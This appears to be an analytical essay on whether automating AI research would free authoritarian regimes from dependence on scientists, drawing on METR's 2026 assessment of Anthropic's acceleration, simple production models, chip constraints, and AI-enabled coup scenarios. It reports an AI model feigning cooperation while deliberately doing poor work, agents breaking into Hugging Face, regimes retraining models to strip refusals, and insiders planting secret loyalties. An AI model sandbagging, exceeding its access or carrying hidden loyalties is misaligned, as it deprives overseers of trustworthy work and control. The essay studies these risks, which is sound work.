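Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a broader version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, and attempts to seize power have failed when too many of them refused to cooperate. Advanced AI could do their jobs. The paper warns of AI systems openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and small groups with exclusive access to the most powerful models. It is about coups, but scientists' refusal to cooperate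 has also sometimes limited what a ruler could do.

### How far automation has gone

AI already does much of the routine work of AI research, though people still direct it. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*.

The best outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's main index of benchmarks grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8.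 METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. But it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

These figures are uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the speed-up falls to 1.4 times when the calculation includes other companies' models, and that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. He reasons that a company with faster researchers would also give them more computing power for experiments, and that this explains much of the gain. He infers this from Anthropic's incentives. METR saw internal data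 but calls its own figure a guess.

AI has also made discoveries in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model thus solved or made progress on roughly one problem in eleven, with little human guidance beyond the choice of problem. Mathematics suits this approach unusually well because mathematicians or a computer program can check a proof without running an experiment.

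Many forecasters expect the remaining human role to shrink soon. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reports that all its contributors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes an extrapolation from Anthropic's data that puts nearly full automation at the end of 2027.

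Both forecasts depend on recent trends continuing. *When AI Builds AI*, published in January 2026 by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, warned that the available evidence was too limited to forecast automated AI research. METR has since supplied better evidence, but only about one company.

### Losing 20 researchers out of 100

Suppose a regime has 100 equally productive researchers and drives out 20. If output is proportional to the number of researchers, it falls by 20%. If the regime also has AI that does the work of 900 researchers and can replace a human at any task, losing the same 20 people reduces its research workforce from the equivalent of 1,000 researchers to 980, and output falls by only 2%.

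The loss is larger if AI makes people more productive but cannot replace them. Suppose output equals *A* × √*H*, where *H* is human input and *A* is the productivity multiplier from AI. If departures cut *H* from 100 to 80, output falls by about 11%, because √80 is 89% of √100. Adding more AI raises *A*, but this scales output by the same factor with or without the departures, so the loss stays at about 11%.

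Real researchers are not equally productive, as Germany's dismissal of many of its most-cited physicists showed. The table therefore also shows the result if the 20 who leave had been doing 60% of the human work.

| How AI and people combine | Loss if all 100 are equal | Loss if the 20 did 60% of the work |
|---|---|---|
| AI can replace people at everything and adds the work of 900 | 2% | 6% |
| AI multiplies human work, and output varies with its square root | 11% | 37% |
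| Every result must wait for a person, and people have no spare time | 20% | 60% |

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, also uses a square root in a simple model. Her *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) assumes that labor and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so progress on better methods varies with the square root of each. She estimates that AI may have had to increase researchers' labor about tenfold to double Anthropic's overall pace. She compares this increase in labor to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

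Under that assumption, a company that lost a fifth of its people would lose a fifth of its labor and about 11% of its progress. But if AI systems could work without those people, total labor would fall by only 2% and progress by 1%. The result depends mainly on whether AI multiplies the work of human researchers or adds to it. METR found that AI still needs human help with the most important work, which suggests that it was mostly multiplying their work in late 2026.

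### What people would still do

Anthropic thinks people are still better than AI at choosing problems, judging which results to trust and recognizing a dead end. In one of its experiments, Claude agents studied whether a weaker AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours and about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and decided how to score the answers, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

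Human review can also limit how fast research goes. If review takes a tenth of a project's time and AI cannot speed it up, the project can go at most ten times as fast, even if everything else becomes instantaneous. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot check code as quickly as Claude writes it.

Dogma does particular damage to the tasks that would remain for people. Tupolev's imprisoned engineers succeeded at a task with a clear goal, but Stalin failed when he had to decide whose results about wheat to believe. Officials who are afraid to choose the right problem could assign a thousand AI researchers to the wrong one. But automated research would suit a ruler who can set a measurable target, as Beria did for Steenbeck's centrifuge.

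AI may take over some of this judgment too. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate model judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The comparison favors the models because Anthropic picked human mistakes, but it shows that the models were improving.

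Replacing scientists with AI would also remove some independent critics. Copies of one model have the same training, so they are more likely than scientists from rival laboratories to repeat one another's errors. A ruler can also ignore critics more easily if he does not need their work. In 1955, nuclear weapons designers could sign the Letter of Three Hundred against Lysenko partly because the Soviet government needed them.

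### Chips, power and engineers

Automation makes a regime less dependent on scientists but more dependent on chips. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress varies with labor to the power 0.55 and research computing power to the power 0.45. Under this formula, losing a fifth of its labor would slow a regime by only 12%. A regime with as much labor as the leader but a tenth of the computing power would advance at about 35% of the leader's speed (0.1^0.45). If AI did all the labor, that regime would also have only a tenth as many AI workers, because they run on chips too, and its speed would fall to 10% of the leader's.

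An isolated country would find it hard to make advanced AI chips. Most come from factories in Taiwan that depend on machines made only by ASML, a Dutch company, and the United States bars sales of such chips to Iran and North Korea. A fanatical regime might still rent or smuggle some. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the leading American developers together probably used less than half, with the rest spread among many other users. Epoch AI thinks the top developers may take a much larger share within a few years, which would leave less for anyone else.

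A large data center can use as much electricity as a city, and Anthropic lists the growth of power grids among the possible limits on AI progress. A dictator can give a data center priority over homes and factories, as Kim Jong Un gives missile scientists priority for food. But a poor country may not generate enough power for several data centers, and their size, power use and cooling make them hard to hide from satellites.

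Data is probably a smaller obstacle. Much of the text that models learn from is public, and an automated researcher can produce new data by running experiments, if it has the chips. The regime would still need engineers to keep thousands of chips working together. It would need far fewer people than a national scientific establishment employs, so it could house and guard them as the Soviet Union did in its closed cities. But each engineer would have more power to sabotage the system or copy its models.

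### Building, buying, downloading or stealing a model

| Route | What the regime gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Control of the model and the skill to make the next one | Requires the most chips, money and experienced people |
| Buying access | A current public model without the work of training it | The supplier can monitor use, refuse requests or end the service |
| Downloading open weights | A copy that the developer cannot take back | Trails the best models |
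| Stealing weights | Possibly an unreleased model at the frontier | The copy ages, and the theft may fail or provoke retaliation |

Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan cannot realistically build a leading model, and a supplier can cut off a regime that buys access. The easiest way for them to get a capable model and keep control of it is to download one with open weights. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, notes that open-weight models trail the frontier by more than comparisons of public models suggest, because companies keep stronger models for internal use.

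A regime could gain more by stealing a model's weights than the Soviet Union gained by stealing the design of the atomic bomb. The Soviets still had to make plutonium, whereas a stolen model works as soon as someone runs it on suitable chips. If the model can also do AI research, the regime gets something more like a whole research staff than a design.

Even so, the weights do not include the training data, the training software or the developer's unwritten experience. According to METR, Anthropic said its redactions removed information that could speed up other AI developers, so the company evidently thinks that know-how is worth protecting. A capable model might work out some of it, but the regime would need computing power for that.

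### Why a lag of months matters more

The length of tasks that AI models can reliably complete on their own has been doubling about every four months, according to Anthropic. At that rate, the models of a regime six months behind can manage tasks about 2.8 times shorter (2^(6/4)). When the leader's model can do a task that takes a person 12 hours, the follower's can do one of about four hours. At the earlier rate of doubling every seven months, the same lag would be a factor of 1.8. At the faster rate, a lag of four years, like the Soviet Union's with the atomic bomb, would be a factor of about 4,000.

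A single theft would not keep a regime at the frontier for long. Suppose it steals the leader's best model but can advance only a tenth as fast because it has a tenth of the chips. If the length of tasks the leader's models can handle doubles every four months, it would grow eightfold in a year. The regime would lengthen the tasks its stolen model can handle by only 23%, so the leader's models could handle tasks 6.5 times as long as the regime's.

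A factor of 2.8 in task length does not mean 2.8 times the military or economic power. The difference might hardly matter, or it might let the leader find and exploit flaws in the follower's computers before the follower could repair them. Progress could also stall, which would give followers time to catch up. Anthropic considers this possible but unlikely. If AI research speeds up further, the same lag in months will mean a larger gap in ability.

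### AI researchers that refuse or resist

An AI system that does research cannot emigrate as a human scientist might, but it may refuse to help. Companies train their models to decline some requests, such as those for help making weapons. A regime that buys access to a model has to work around these refusals, and the supplier may notice its attempts. A regime that has the model's weights can retrain it to comply, much as Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to remove its censorship, so open refusal is weak protection against such a regime.

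Hidden resistance would be harder to deal with. A model that had learned to value honesty or human rights might appear to cooperate while deliberately doing poor work. It could also pursue an aim unrelated to politics, as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have done. A regime that had driven out its independent scientists would have fewer people able to notice such behavior, and might have to rely on another AI system to check the first.

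An AI system doing research might also resist doctrine in a milder way, by reporting an unwelcome finding. This is unlikely to cause much trouble in AI research itself, because no fanatical regime has an official theory of how to train a neural network. In economics or agriculture, the ruler could face the choice that Stalin faced over wheat. Punishing the people who passed on the result and retraining the model would not prevent the crops from failing.

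### Capturing a leading country or company

Fanatics could also take over a country that is already at the frontier. The Nazis did this in 1933, when Germany was among the world's leaders in physics. Within months they began driving out many of its best scientists. A movement that captured a leading AI country today would inherit its chips, power stations and models, and would keep them even if many of the people who understood the models left.

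How long an inherited lead might last depends on how much a purge slows research. If the captured country is six months ahead and a purge slows its research by 11%, as in the square-root case, a rival advancing at the country's old speed would need almost five years to catch up. If AI could replace the lost researchers and the slowdown were only 2%, the rival would need 25 years. If the purge removed the best people and cut progress by 37%, it would need about 16 months. Even 16 months might be too long if the lead already gave the new rulers a decisive advantage. These estimates leave out other damage, such as sanctions on chips or a civil war.

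Davidson and his co-authors warn that a few insiders at a company could give an AI system a secret loyalty to themselves, and that later models might inherit that loyalty if the system helped to build them. The insiders would not need to persuade most of their colleagues, or even tell them.

Employees can still sometimes restrain the people who run an AI company. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within five days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The staff were supporting a leader rather than resisting one, but their threat worked because the company needed them. The same threat would be weaker at a company whose models did most of the research. That company would still depend on electricity, data centers and a government that could send in the police. Seizing control of such a company would therefore be most dangerous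 if the government failed to notice or took part.

Outsiders may find it hard to tell when a company has stopped needing most of its researchers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July, but that the catastrophic risks from them were low. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee a company's AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. These figures would help, but they need independent checks. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic canceled METR's planned check of how the company divided computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. Fanatics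 who had secretly taken over a company would have good reason to cancel such checks or publish false figures.
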